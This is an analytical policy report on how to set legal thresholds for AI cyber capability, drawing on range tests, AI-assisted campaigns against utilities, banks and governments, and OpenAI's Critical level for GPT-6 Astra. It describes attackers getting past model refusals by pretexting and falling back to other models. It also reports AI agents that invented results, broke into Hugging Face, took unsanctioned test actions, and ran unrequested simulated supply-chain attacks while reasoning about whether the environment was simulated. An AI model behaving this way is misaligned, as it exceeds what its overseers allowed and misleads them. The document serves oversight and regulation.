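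Frenos sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. Because it did not name the models, nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison or find out whether the weaker models lacked the knowledge or refused the task. But Frenos used a simple harness, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks a better one could have raised the scores.

The most worrying result for a regulator may be that the best foreign open-weight model, in the middle of the table, did better than three models that Frenos placed at the frontier. If that holds up, a law that covered only the most advanced models, judged by general reputation or training compute, could miss a model that was better at planning attacks on waterworks than some of the models it covered.

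### What three successes in ten can tell a regulator

Suppose a law covered any model that could complete a particular range, such as The Last Ones. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of its first ten attempts there, but its true success rate, meaning its rate over a very large number of attempts, might be much higher or lower than 30%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, a model would succeed three or more times in ten attempts only about 1 time in 40, and three or fewer successes would be equally rare if the true rate were 65%.

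An attacker may need to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 30%, that chance is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, for five attempts and 97% for ten. The table applies this formula to both ends of the interval for each result on The Last Ones.

| Complete attacks | Model | Plausible true success rate | Chance of at least one success in five attempts |
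|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% to 31% | 0% to 84% |
| 1 of 10 | Kimi K3 | 0.3% to 45% | 1% to 95% |
| 3 of 10 | Mythos Preview in April; GPT-5.5 | 7% to 65% | 29% to over 99% |
| 6 of 10 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 26% to 88% | 78% to over 99% |

Even a model that never finished in ten attempts might therefore be dangerous if an attacker can let it try repeatedly. The increase from three successes to six between the two versions of Mythos Preview could also be partly luck, because two versions with the same true rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The Zero Energy result is much firmer, because 12 successes in 12 attempts imply a true rate above about 73% on that range.

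The formula overstates an attacker's chances if a model keeps failing at the same obstacle. Irregular's tests suggest that this happens. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios but never on the tenth, and more attempts at that one might not have helped. A failed attempt may also alert the defenders, who can then block the route it used, but an attacker who does not care which waterworks they hit can move on to the next. Counting only successful attacks would also miss the damage that failed ones can do in an industrial network, where, Sabin notes, unexpected traffic or commands can disrupt the equipment.

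A threshold must specify the number of attempts. Suppose a rule covers any model that finishes The Last Ones at least three times in ten. A model with a true success rate of exactly 30% would escape the rule 38% of the time, and one with a true rate of 10% would be covered 7% of the time. A developer could also test several nearly identical versions and release one that happened to succeed only twice. With thirty successes in a hundred attempts, the interval would narrow to between 21% and 40%. A full run with Opus 4.6 cost AISI roughly $85, so a hundred would cost about $8,500, which is not enough by itself to justify a regulator stopping at ten.

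The rule must also set the token limit for each attempt, because a developer who chose the limit could determine whether the model succeeded. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens. In AISI's tests of shorter tasks, GPT-5.5 could not reliably solve one long task within the limit of 2.5 million tokens, but it solved that task on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

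The harness and the safeguards need to be specified with the same precision. AISI says that better software around the model, or a person guiding it, could improve on the Zero Energy results. It tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, whereas ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. Both kinds of test are useful, because testing without safeguards measures what the model could do for someone who stole it or bypassed them, while testing with safeguards measures what the product will do for a customer. Regulators usually depend on the developer for access to a model without safeguards, so a law that relies on testing one has to require developers to provide that access.

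The law also needs a tester that can keep working. AISI suspended its highest-risk cyber tests after reporting unsanctioned actions by its test agents in August, and could not resume most evaluation activity until around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If a rule had depended on AISI's verdict on each new model, no verdict on the riskiest capabilities would have been available for several weeks.

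### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

AISI measures the pace of progress with shorter tasks that each test a narrow skill, such as reverse engineering software or breaking into a web application. It has timed human experts on more than a third of these tasks and uses experts' estimates for the others. It then calculates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens. That length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

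In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. At the revised rate, the length grows 5.9-fold in a year rather than 2.8-fold. The estimate stays between 4.1 and 5 months when any single model is left out. Software engineering results from METR, a non-profit research group, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

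Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether progress had sped up or made a one-time jump, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The trend is therefore most uncertain for the models that matter most to lawmakers today. The trend also measures isolated skills rather than whole attacks, although progress on the ranges has been at least as striking.

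A threshold fixed in a statute would cover more and more models as they improved. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, and by August the models that had finished it included an open-weight one. A rule meant to single out one or two exceptional systems would by then have covered several companies' ordinary products. The threshold would still be valid, because a network that one model can break into is no safer when other models can do the same. A rule that raised its threshold to keep pace with the most capable models would have stopped covering models that were still dangerous to a poorly defended waterworks.

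### How far open-weight models lag behind

A developer can monitor how customers use a closed model, ban those who misuse it, and withdraw the model altogether. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and remove its safeguards. Access restrictions can therefore keep a capability out of general circulation for roughly the time between a closed model's first success and the release of a comparable open-weight model, or less if someone steals the closed model or gets round its safeguards.

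In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The estimate rests mainly on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. On the shorter tasks, it did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the evidence from the ranges as weaker because it has only a few ranges. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

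Safeguards did little to hold the open models back. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, refused some tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. At advertised prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones would cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6, so an attacker could buy about seventy V4-Pro attempts for the price of one with Opus. If a model succeeded only once in twenty attempts, seventy attempts would give it a 97% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts would probably not help V4-Pro much, because on average it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was released.

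The results for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July, show that the lag depends heavily on the measure. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones a little over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to do so. But it averaged 17 steps, only one more than Opus 4.6, which was five months older, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. CAISI also found that Kimi K3 could not turn any of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench into an exploit that ran the attacker's own code, while the most capable models did so for 20 on average. Open-weight models were still far behind on these other measures, but a regulator who looked only for the first complete attack would conclude that they had nearly caught up.

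Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during these tests. It succeeded only once, but that means an open-weight model can now take over a small, weakly defended network, though probably not reliably, when someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

Haigh said in December that open-weight models with cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's would probably appear during 2027, according to Help Net Security. This forecast relies on an AISI estimate that the lag is four to six months. It assumes that open-weight developers can reproduce the large jumps of 2026 as quickly as they reproduced earlier progress, but AISI had cautioned in July that its results could not be used to predict whether they can.

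## AI-assisted attacks on water, banks, hospitals and governments

Real intruders face defenders and unfamiliar equipment, which the test ranges mostly leave out. By late 2026, security firms and government agencies had described several campaigns in which AI systems did much of the technical work of attacking government offices, banks and private companies. None of the attacks with documented AI use had a confirmed physical effect on infrastructure. An attack on French supermarkets in October 2026 did cause physical damage, but nobody has shown that the attackers used AI.

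### The Monterrey water utility

The case closest to the invented waterworks comes from Monterrey, Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations with help from Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. The security company Gambit Security recovered the intruder's files and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, to examine those concerning the city's water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written.

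The intruder got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that passes data between industrial equipment and office computers and lets staff monitor and control machinery through a web page. The intruder had shown no earlier interest in such equipment, but Claude identified the server as a valuable target and noticed that a single password protected the page. It then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of factory-set passwords and others specific to the utility, and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder had reached the operational equipment.

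This attempt did not depend on a software flaw, new or old. Claude also wrote the intruder's main tool, a 17,000-line program for jobs such as collecting passwords and moving between machines, but the program used published techniques. According to Dragos, Claude mainly contributed speed, building in hours what would normally take days or weeks. It also supplied knowledge of industrial systems that the intruder apparently lacked. That knowledge was enough to recognise a route to the pumps, but the passwords failed, so the case does not show whether Claude could have helped anyone operate the pumps.

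Dragos concluded that current models give attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems. That conclusion is more credible because Dragos sells industrial security and might profit from alarm.

Over the whole campaign, the intruder stole up to 150 gigabytes of data, including 195 million taxpayer records, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. Gambit says AI tools did the vast majority of the technical work, including customising exploits. But Cybersecurity Dive reports that the intruder hacked several of the organisations manually.

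### Industrial controllers on the open internet

In August 2026, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens S7 industrial controllers. The attackers disguised the scripts as monitoring tools and used scanning services to find controllers exposed to the internet. The targeted sectors include energy, water treatment and chemical processing (NSA, 2026). The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

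Attackers had been getting into such equipment for years without AI. *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a blog post by Hammer based largely on agency documents, argues that every confirmed cyber incident at a US water plant, pipeline or power facility began with a weakness such as a shared password, a factory default or an open remote login. In Muleshoe, Texas, in January 2024, attackers needed only to guess a weak password to get into a control screen, and the attack caused a water tank to overflow for 30 to 45 minutes.

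### Banks

The largest reported campaign against banks came from CyberCartel, a criminal group active since at least 2012. On 21 October 2026, the security start-up Straiker reported that the group had aimed AI agents at more than 400 financial institutions in Latin America. DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı* describes how the group built the system on an open-source tool for automated security testing, using Claude, xAI's Grok and Moonshot AI's Kimi. The agents researched targets, chose methods of attack, collected passwords and customer data, and got into some bank accounts with very little human help.

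The criminals told the models that the work was academic research or an authorised test. If Claude or another model refused, the system passed the request to Kimi. If Kimi also refused, the system ran attack code that the group had written in advance. A refusal by one company's model would not have stopped an attack designed this way. Anthropic later blocked the group's access, according to Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks*.

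Straiker found a copy of the group's database with 4,493 records, including 903 account numbers. It also counted more than 200 recorded flaws in the targets' systems, some previously undocumented, so the campaign probably involved some new vulnerabilities. Straiker did not say how many institutions the group had entered or how much money it had taken, although the Tom's Hardware headline says that the group stole passwords and details from over 400. The technology news site The Information saw records of sensitive data from one institution. Straiker named no banks, and Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) says that the accusations and the scale of the damage still need independent confirmation.

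In South Korea, attackers used ARTEX, another open-source testing tool, to help steal personal data on about 67,000 people from financial institutions, according to an FBI alert of 13 November 2026 summarised in NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*. ARTEX turns a plain-language goal into commands but has no model of its own, so users connect it to one. On the attackers' machines, the FBI found mostly Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, which showed no visible safeguards when a user described the work as a penetration test (an authorised attack on a client's network). In some intrusions, the attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate.

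Figures from such campaigns often combine attempted and successful break-ins. After attackers compromised a backup service called ConnectWise, they tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 customers. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* stresses that these were attempts, while The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says the attackers gained access. The Vanguard USA also cites the security company CrowdStrike as saying that a Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. Juno News' *AI cyberattacks target banks worldwide*, which appears to describe the same campaign, reports over 200 targets but confirmed access at only nine. A harm trigger based on the number of victims would have to define a victim.

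### Hospitals, emergency services and governments

There is less evidence about hospitals. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies, and had then demanded money for not publishing it. Claude looked for ways into networks, collected passwords, entered the networks, and helped decide which data to take and how much to demand. The reported harm was theft and extortion, and Anthropic is the only source for most of these details. The FBI's ARTEX alert lists health care and government among the targeted sectors, but IBTimes UK notes that it names no hospital or government department with a confirmed breach.

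In November 2025, Anthropic described a more ambitious operation that it called GTG-1002. Spies had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including government agencies, banks and chemical manufacturers. They posed as employees of security firms testing defences. The Decoder's *Anthropic uncovers first large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack* reports that Claude then did reconnaissance, wrote custom exploit code, collected passwords and extracted data, while people stepped in at a few decision points. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. The reports do not mention any zero-day exploits.

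Anthropic said that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, and called this the first documented large-scale attack "executed without substantial human intervention". The percentage is hard to interpret because it refers to tactical operations, and an agent that sends thousands of requests can perform nearly all of those while people make the few decisions the campaign depends on. Claude also reported invented results, so the operators had to check everything it claimed to have achieved. Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack* quotes Anthropic's admission that this made the operation less effective.

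Outsiders also lacked the information to check Anthropic's account. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, asked how the company had noticed the attack and identified the group, and who the targets were. Anthropic attributed the attack "with high confidence" to a group backed by the Chinese state, but China rejected this and independent agencies had not confirmed it, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*.

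Later reports have not settled how autonomous real attacks are. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* describes two campaigns against Latin American governments and financial firms in which agents carried out attacks from first access to data theft. But Charl van der Walt, head of security research at Orange Cyberdefense, said in November 2026 that none of the incidents his team had analysed was a fully automated AI attack. Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești* reports this from a *Financial Times* analysis. A law that singled out "autonomous" attacks would have to state which decisions a person could make in an attack that still counted as autonomous.

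### A criminal zero-day and a hundred companies

A criminal group has also used an AI model to help discover a vulnerability and turn it into a zero-day exploit, according to *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026), given to US lawmakers in June on behalf of Google's threat intelligence group. The criminals planned to use the exploit against many victims at once, but Google and the software's maker fixed the flaw first. This was the only such case Google had confirmed, though Joyce expected that other zero-days developed with AI were already in use. She did not say how much of the work the criminals had done themselves.

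By October, AI agents were breaking into companies in large numbers. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, discovered that criminals had accidentally left their copies of Cairn, an open-source AI platform, exposed to the internet, which let him watch them at work. *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, says that the most active of them used DeepSeek and Claude Code to attack more than 1,200 sites and break into over 100. The hacker supplied fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours, and the whole campaign cost roughly $5,000.

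The agents succeeded at about one site in twelve, but the hacker could afford the failures because each success cost roughly $50. At one large company, the agents found no weakness in the public application, so they searched for related systems and found an exposed control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they had exploited a subtle flaw in the panel to run commands on the server. If their report was accurate, they had both discovered a vulnerability and generated an exploit for it.

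Several victims confirmed incidents, but the known damage was limited. The home appliance maker SharkNinja said the hacker had reached only a separate site with product support information. The farm equipment maker Deere saw no sign of access to sensitive data, and Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker had taken overall. In September, Gambit documented another, more obviously harmful campaign that used AI agents to compromise 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 payment card records, according to Mediafax's *Un hacker a spart peste 100 de site-uri folosind inteligența artificială*.

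### The French refrigerators

On the night of 11–12 October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration systems in French supermarkets and raised some temperatures to 50°C. The finance minister said the attack affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets (Hindustan Times, *Cyberattack targets refrigerators at French supermarkets*). Shops threw away spoiled food, and prosecutors investigated reports of fires. In one shop, the heat set off the sprinklers, which flooded the stock room. The head of the Intermarché chain expected national losses to exceed "tens of millions of euros" (ITPro, *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*).

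The attack probably required little skill. Danfoss, a Danish company that made much of the equipment, said most of the affected systems were old products that no longer received security updates. Experts told Reuters that it looked like a basic stunt made possible by missed updates and control pages open to the internet, as The Indian Express' *How hackers overheated French supermarket fridges* reports. An engineer at the French security firm Synacktiv said a 15-year-old could have done it, according to Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems*.

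After the attack, the security company Claroty showed that AI could have helped. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the public software of a Danfoss controller, the AK-SM 800A, and references to flaws that Claroty had documented in August. Within 28 minutes, and for about $6, the researchers had full control of a laboratory unit. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *28 minutes et 6 dollars* reports that when Claude took the wrong approach to the flaw that allows an attacker to bypass the login, the researchers had to redirect it and give it a suitable tool. The experiment therefore tested exploit generation from known flaws, with expert help.

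The experiment cannot show what happened in France. Hindustan Times says that nobody has linked the AK-SM 800A to the attack. However, Danfoss named the similar AK-SM800 among the affected systems, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026). Abasto's *Europe's Supermarket Cyberattack Puts U.S. Cold Chains on Alert* notes that nobody has confirmed that the attackers used the flaws Claroty found. Because of old software and exposed control pages, an AI-assisted attack required few resources, but attackers did not need AI to carry one out.

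On 12 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Iran had used "a Chinese model" in the attack. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) reports that he offered no evidence and that Chinese state media denied the claim. If a sanction depended on AI use, his statement alone would not justify it.

### Proving that attackers used AI

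A victim's records may show which commands arrived, but a person, an ordinary script or an AI model could have sent them. Speed is at most weak evidence of a model, since ordinary scripts are fast too. In the better-documented cases, investigators had evidence from the attacker's side. Anthropic could see how its customers used Claude, Gambit recovered the intruder's files, and Fagerland watched exposed attack systems.

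Regulators cannot count on getting such evidence. Only the developer or host of a closed model has its usage records, and no outside company has records when attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines. Even an agent's own logs can be wrong, as in the GTG-1002 case. Amazon recorded ARTEX agents on decoy systems it had set up to attract attackers, but could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere.

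A general rise in attacks is not proof either. *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026), a Reuters survey of 16 cyber incident response, technology and insurance firms, found that most had seen breaches rise dramatically in October, many by between 30% and 100%. But the security firm Rapid7 saw no rise in severe incidents, and two others, Sophos and Huntress, had about as many incidents as a year earlier. Attacks were also increasing before agents became common. Van der Walt's team counted about 1,500 extortion incidents in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025.

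### What a rule on exploit generation would have covered

A rule that applied whenever a model produced a working exploit for a software flaw would have covered several of these attacks, but not the attempt to reach Monterrey's water equipment.

| Attack | Route in, or attempted route | Would the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's criminal case | Zero-day | Yes |
| Over 100 companies | Flaws that agents found in websites and related systems | Yes, if the agents' reports are accurate |
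| CyberCartel | Software flaws and stolen passwords | Probably, but the group also had its own attack code |
| GTG-1002 | Custom exploits and stolen passwords | Yes |
| Mexican government bodies | Customised exploits; manual hacking at several | In part |
| Monterrey water equipment | Password guessing | No |
| ConnectWise customers | Compromised application identities | Not for the sign-in attempts |
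| Siemens controllers | Exposed controllers, some with outdated software | Unclear |
| French refrigerators | Exposed and outdated systems | Unknown, as AI use is unproven |

The answers depend on how the rule defines a vulnerability. If the definition includes configuration mistakes, a factory-set password is a vulnerability and a script that tries such passwords could count as an exploit. The rule would then cover Claude's attempt at Monterrey, but also much routine security testing. If the definition includes only software mistakes, the rule would miss the weaknesses that attackers have most often used against water systems. *The new rules of cybersecurity* (Tyagi and Chandola, 2026) describes a similar pattern in India, where many weaknesses are still exposed credentials and poor access controls, but automation has cut the time from break-in to damage from days to hours.

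A threshold based on the most capable models would miss more attacks. None of these reports identifies Mythos Preview as the attackers' model. The Mexican intruder used GPT-4.1 alongside Claude, and many ARTEX users chose DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. Joyce told lawmakers that attackers do not need breakthrough models, because they can give less capable ones a purpose-built harness.

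## OpenAI's “Critical” cyber level and GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the top cybersecurity level in the company's safety rules. It began releasing the model two days later. The rule defining this level is the fullest published attempt to set a threshold based on vulnerability discovery and exploit generation. It is company policy, not law, but it works as a capability trigger, and a law that copied its wording would have the same ambiguities.

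### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. It focuses on "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attack on French supermarket refrigerators falls far short of that.

A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". (A hardened system is one whose owner has closed the usual weaknesses and switched on the available defences.)

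A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with tools and "without human intervention", it can find unknown flaws and turn them into "functional zero-day exploits". These exploits must be "of all severity levels" and work against "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

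OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never releases it. When OpenAI wrote the rule in April 2025, it had not yet specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and it promised to "halt further development" until it had.

In December 2025, OpenAI explained that High covers models that could develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. On that reading, High already includes zero-days, and Critical differs mainly in the number of systems and the absence of human help. The industrial intrusion criterion matters more for a waterworks, because a model can help with an intrusion without finding any new vulnerability.

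OpenAI evaluates its own models, starting with automated tests. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, can ask for deeper tests, and makes a recommendation. Company leaders then accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. The rule does not apply to other developers' models, and OpenAI does not ordinarily require extra safeguards for a smaller or modified version of a model that was below High.

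OpenAI did not change the wording of the cyber levels in August or September 2026. On 18 August it said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the existing thresholds. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, those thresholds largely date from 2023. Two weeks later, OpenAI still classified Astra under the 2025 definition of Critical, but without the phrase "tool-augmented", which it had already omitted on 7 August. The omission makes little difference because OpenAI's summary of the finding still assumes that the model has suitable tools.

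### What evidence would settle each clause

A test meets the "functional zero-day exploits" clause only if the exploit works and the flaw has no fix, which excludes most benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, for instance, but the flaws in it were already public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says memorization may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but exploited a different old flaw that it remembered.

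OpenAI therefore built a version with 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. While working on these, Astra found and used two zero-days that nobody had asked for. Another internal test used 22 flaws, 21 of which were zero-days. Astra exploited 10 of the 22 targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol exploited one. This is good evidence that Astra can produce zero-day exploits, although OpenAI does not rely on the software in that test for its own security.

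The phrase "of all severity levels", read literally, would exclude a model that produced only the most dangerous exploits. OpenAI presumably means "up to the most severe", and a statute would need to be worded that way.

OpenAI's "Critical" level refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems." OpenAI's own experts tested Astra on two widely used systems, a browser and the core of an operating system. In the browser, Astra combined several previously unknown flaws to run commands outside the sandbox. In the operating system, it took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. An attacker would already need access to the machine to use the operating system exploit.

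In Irregular's broader test of real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets in this test. OpenAI, by contrast, calls both of its own targets hardened. Whether Astra meets the clause depends on which standard of hardening one accepts and whether a handful of product types counts as "many".

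OpenAI does not define "critical" systems either. A browser that billions of people use may well qualify, but a pump controller is a different kind of target, and OpenAI's expert-led tests did not include one. A rule could make the clause more precise by listing products by name, requiring tests on their latest versions with standard protections on, and stating how many a model must break. The list would need to include industrial controllers for the results to show much about a model's ability to attack equipment such as pumps.

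OpenAI's method for testing whether Astra could work without human intervention was strict. The experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and let it use up to 64 helper agents. They were allowed to supervise for safety and check results, but not to supply ideas or steer the research.

Even so, the browser test shows how hard the clause is to apply. Astra had a working exploit after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. This can reasonably be counted as autonomous work, since nobody helped with the exploit itself. A strict reader could object that a person had noticed the problem and set a new task. A complete log of the experts' messages would settle the facts, but the rule would still have to define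 which messages count as intervention.

The best evidence that a model can carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal would come from a range with no planted route, such as AISI's Zero Energy, although its results came after September. It is hard to judge what counts as "novel". OpenAI's examples include new zero-days and new ways of controlling hacked machines. A model that broke into the waterworks with a stolen password, used an engineer's saved login to reach the pumps and stopped them would have carried out the whole attack itself without doing anything novel.

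The 1 September announcement described Astra in terms of the first condition, as able to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI gave no pass mark for this finding. The system card lists numerical thresholds for its biology tests but none for its cyber tests, and the framework allows a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Two honest panels could therefore disagree about the same results, which matters more once a penalty depends on the answer.

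### From a precaution to a release

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as a precaution. Acting on suspicion helps safety because OpenAI can apply safeguards before it has proof of the capability.

The company took the same approach with Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for the model. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model's actions and written reasoning wherever Astra worked as an agent.

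OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited a July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by other OpenAI agents as a second reason for caution. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) writes that the new monitoring requires about 20% more computation. The large run restarted on 28 August, four days before OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical.

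These delays were real but narrower than the halt the framework promised, because smaller-scale work had continued under tighter controls. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and in mid-August 2026 it was still working on the rewrite. When it released Astra, it published a summary of that model's safeguards and judged them sufficient. Outsiders cannot tell from the summary what standard the next Critical model will have to meet.

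### One model, two levels of access

The release that began on 3 September gave ordinary users a restricted version of Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first, and vetted defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

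The restrictions greatly reduce how often Astra generates exploits. In OpenAI's tests of defensive tasks, Astra with ordinary access completed 2.4% of requests for an exploit that proves a flaw is real, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorised attack exercises, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. A regulator who tested only the ordinary product might conclude that Astra could barely write exploits.

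OpenAI applies the Critical label to the underlying model, not to the restricted product. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests designed to defeat its refusals, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters back up those refusals, and when four private testing firms tested the whole system, none found a bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. These results support the decision to release Astra, but the safeguards do not make the underlying model less capable.

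The catastrophes OpenAI lists for prevention include disruption of industrial control systems and other critical infrastructure, a self-spreading exploit for widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. OpenAI therefore considers critical infrastructure when it decides which safeguards are enough, but its definition of Critical does not require a demonstration on an infrastructure network.

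### AISI's simulated supply-chain attack

Even without a malicious user, a model may attack something nobody asked it to attack. AISI tested Astra for this before the release. It gave the model hard cybersecurity challenges in which other AI models simulated every response from the outside world, so Astra could not reach any real system. In some runs, Astra went outside its assignment and carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software the target gets from somebody else. It tried to get malicious code accepted into a simulated open-source project.

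With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, pre-release Astra completed an unrequested simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AISI results published on 28 September and reported in The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Astra's greater skill may account for some of the gap, because completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness to break rules.

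In AISI's results for the system card, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the assignment did not mention whether it could use the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when the assignment more clearly ruled this out. It often asked for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In its reasoning, it frequently considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave on a real network. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card.

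OpenAI had reported the opposite trend. Its own test placed tempting but forbidden targets near very hard tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol went for the targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI had designed the test with the Hugging Face break-in in mind. It later warned that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and AISI's test is one such setting.

Neither figure directly shows whether Astra is Critical, because the definition concerns what a model can do, and a model that never exceeded its instructions could still meet it. But how often a model exceeds its instructions affects how dangerous it is to its developer and to anyone on the same network, so a law with a capability trigger would need a separate duty to test for this behavior.

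### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind draw the line

Other leading developers have used less specific cyber thresholds. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* bases its threshold on whether a model gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. That requires a forecast of harm rather than evidence of a particular technical feat, such as a zero-day exploit. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set formal thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, but listed cyber operations only as an area that needed investigation. Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026 and two months later withheld Mythos Preview, partly because of the model's skill at exploitation. A model could therefore cross one company's cyber threshold even though another company has no equivalent.

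### A rule that the company can rewrite

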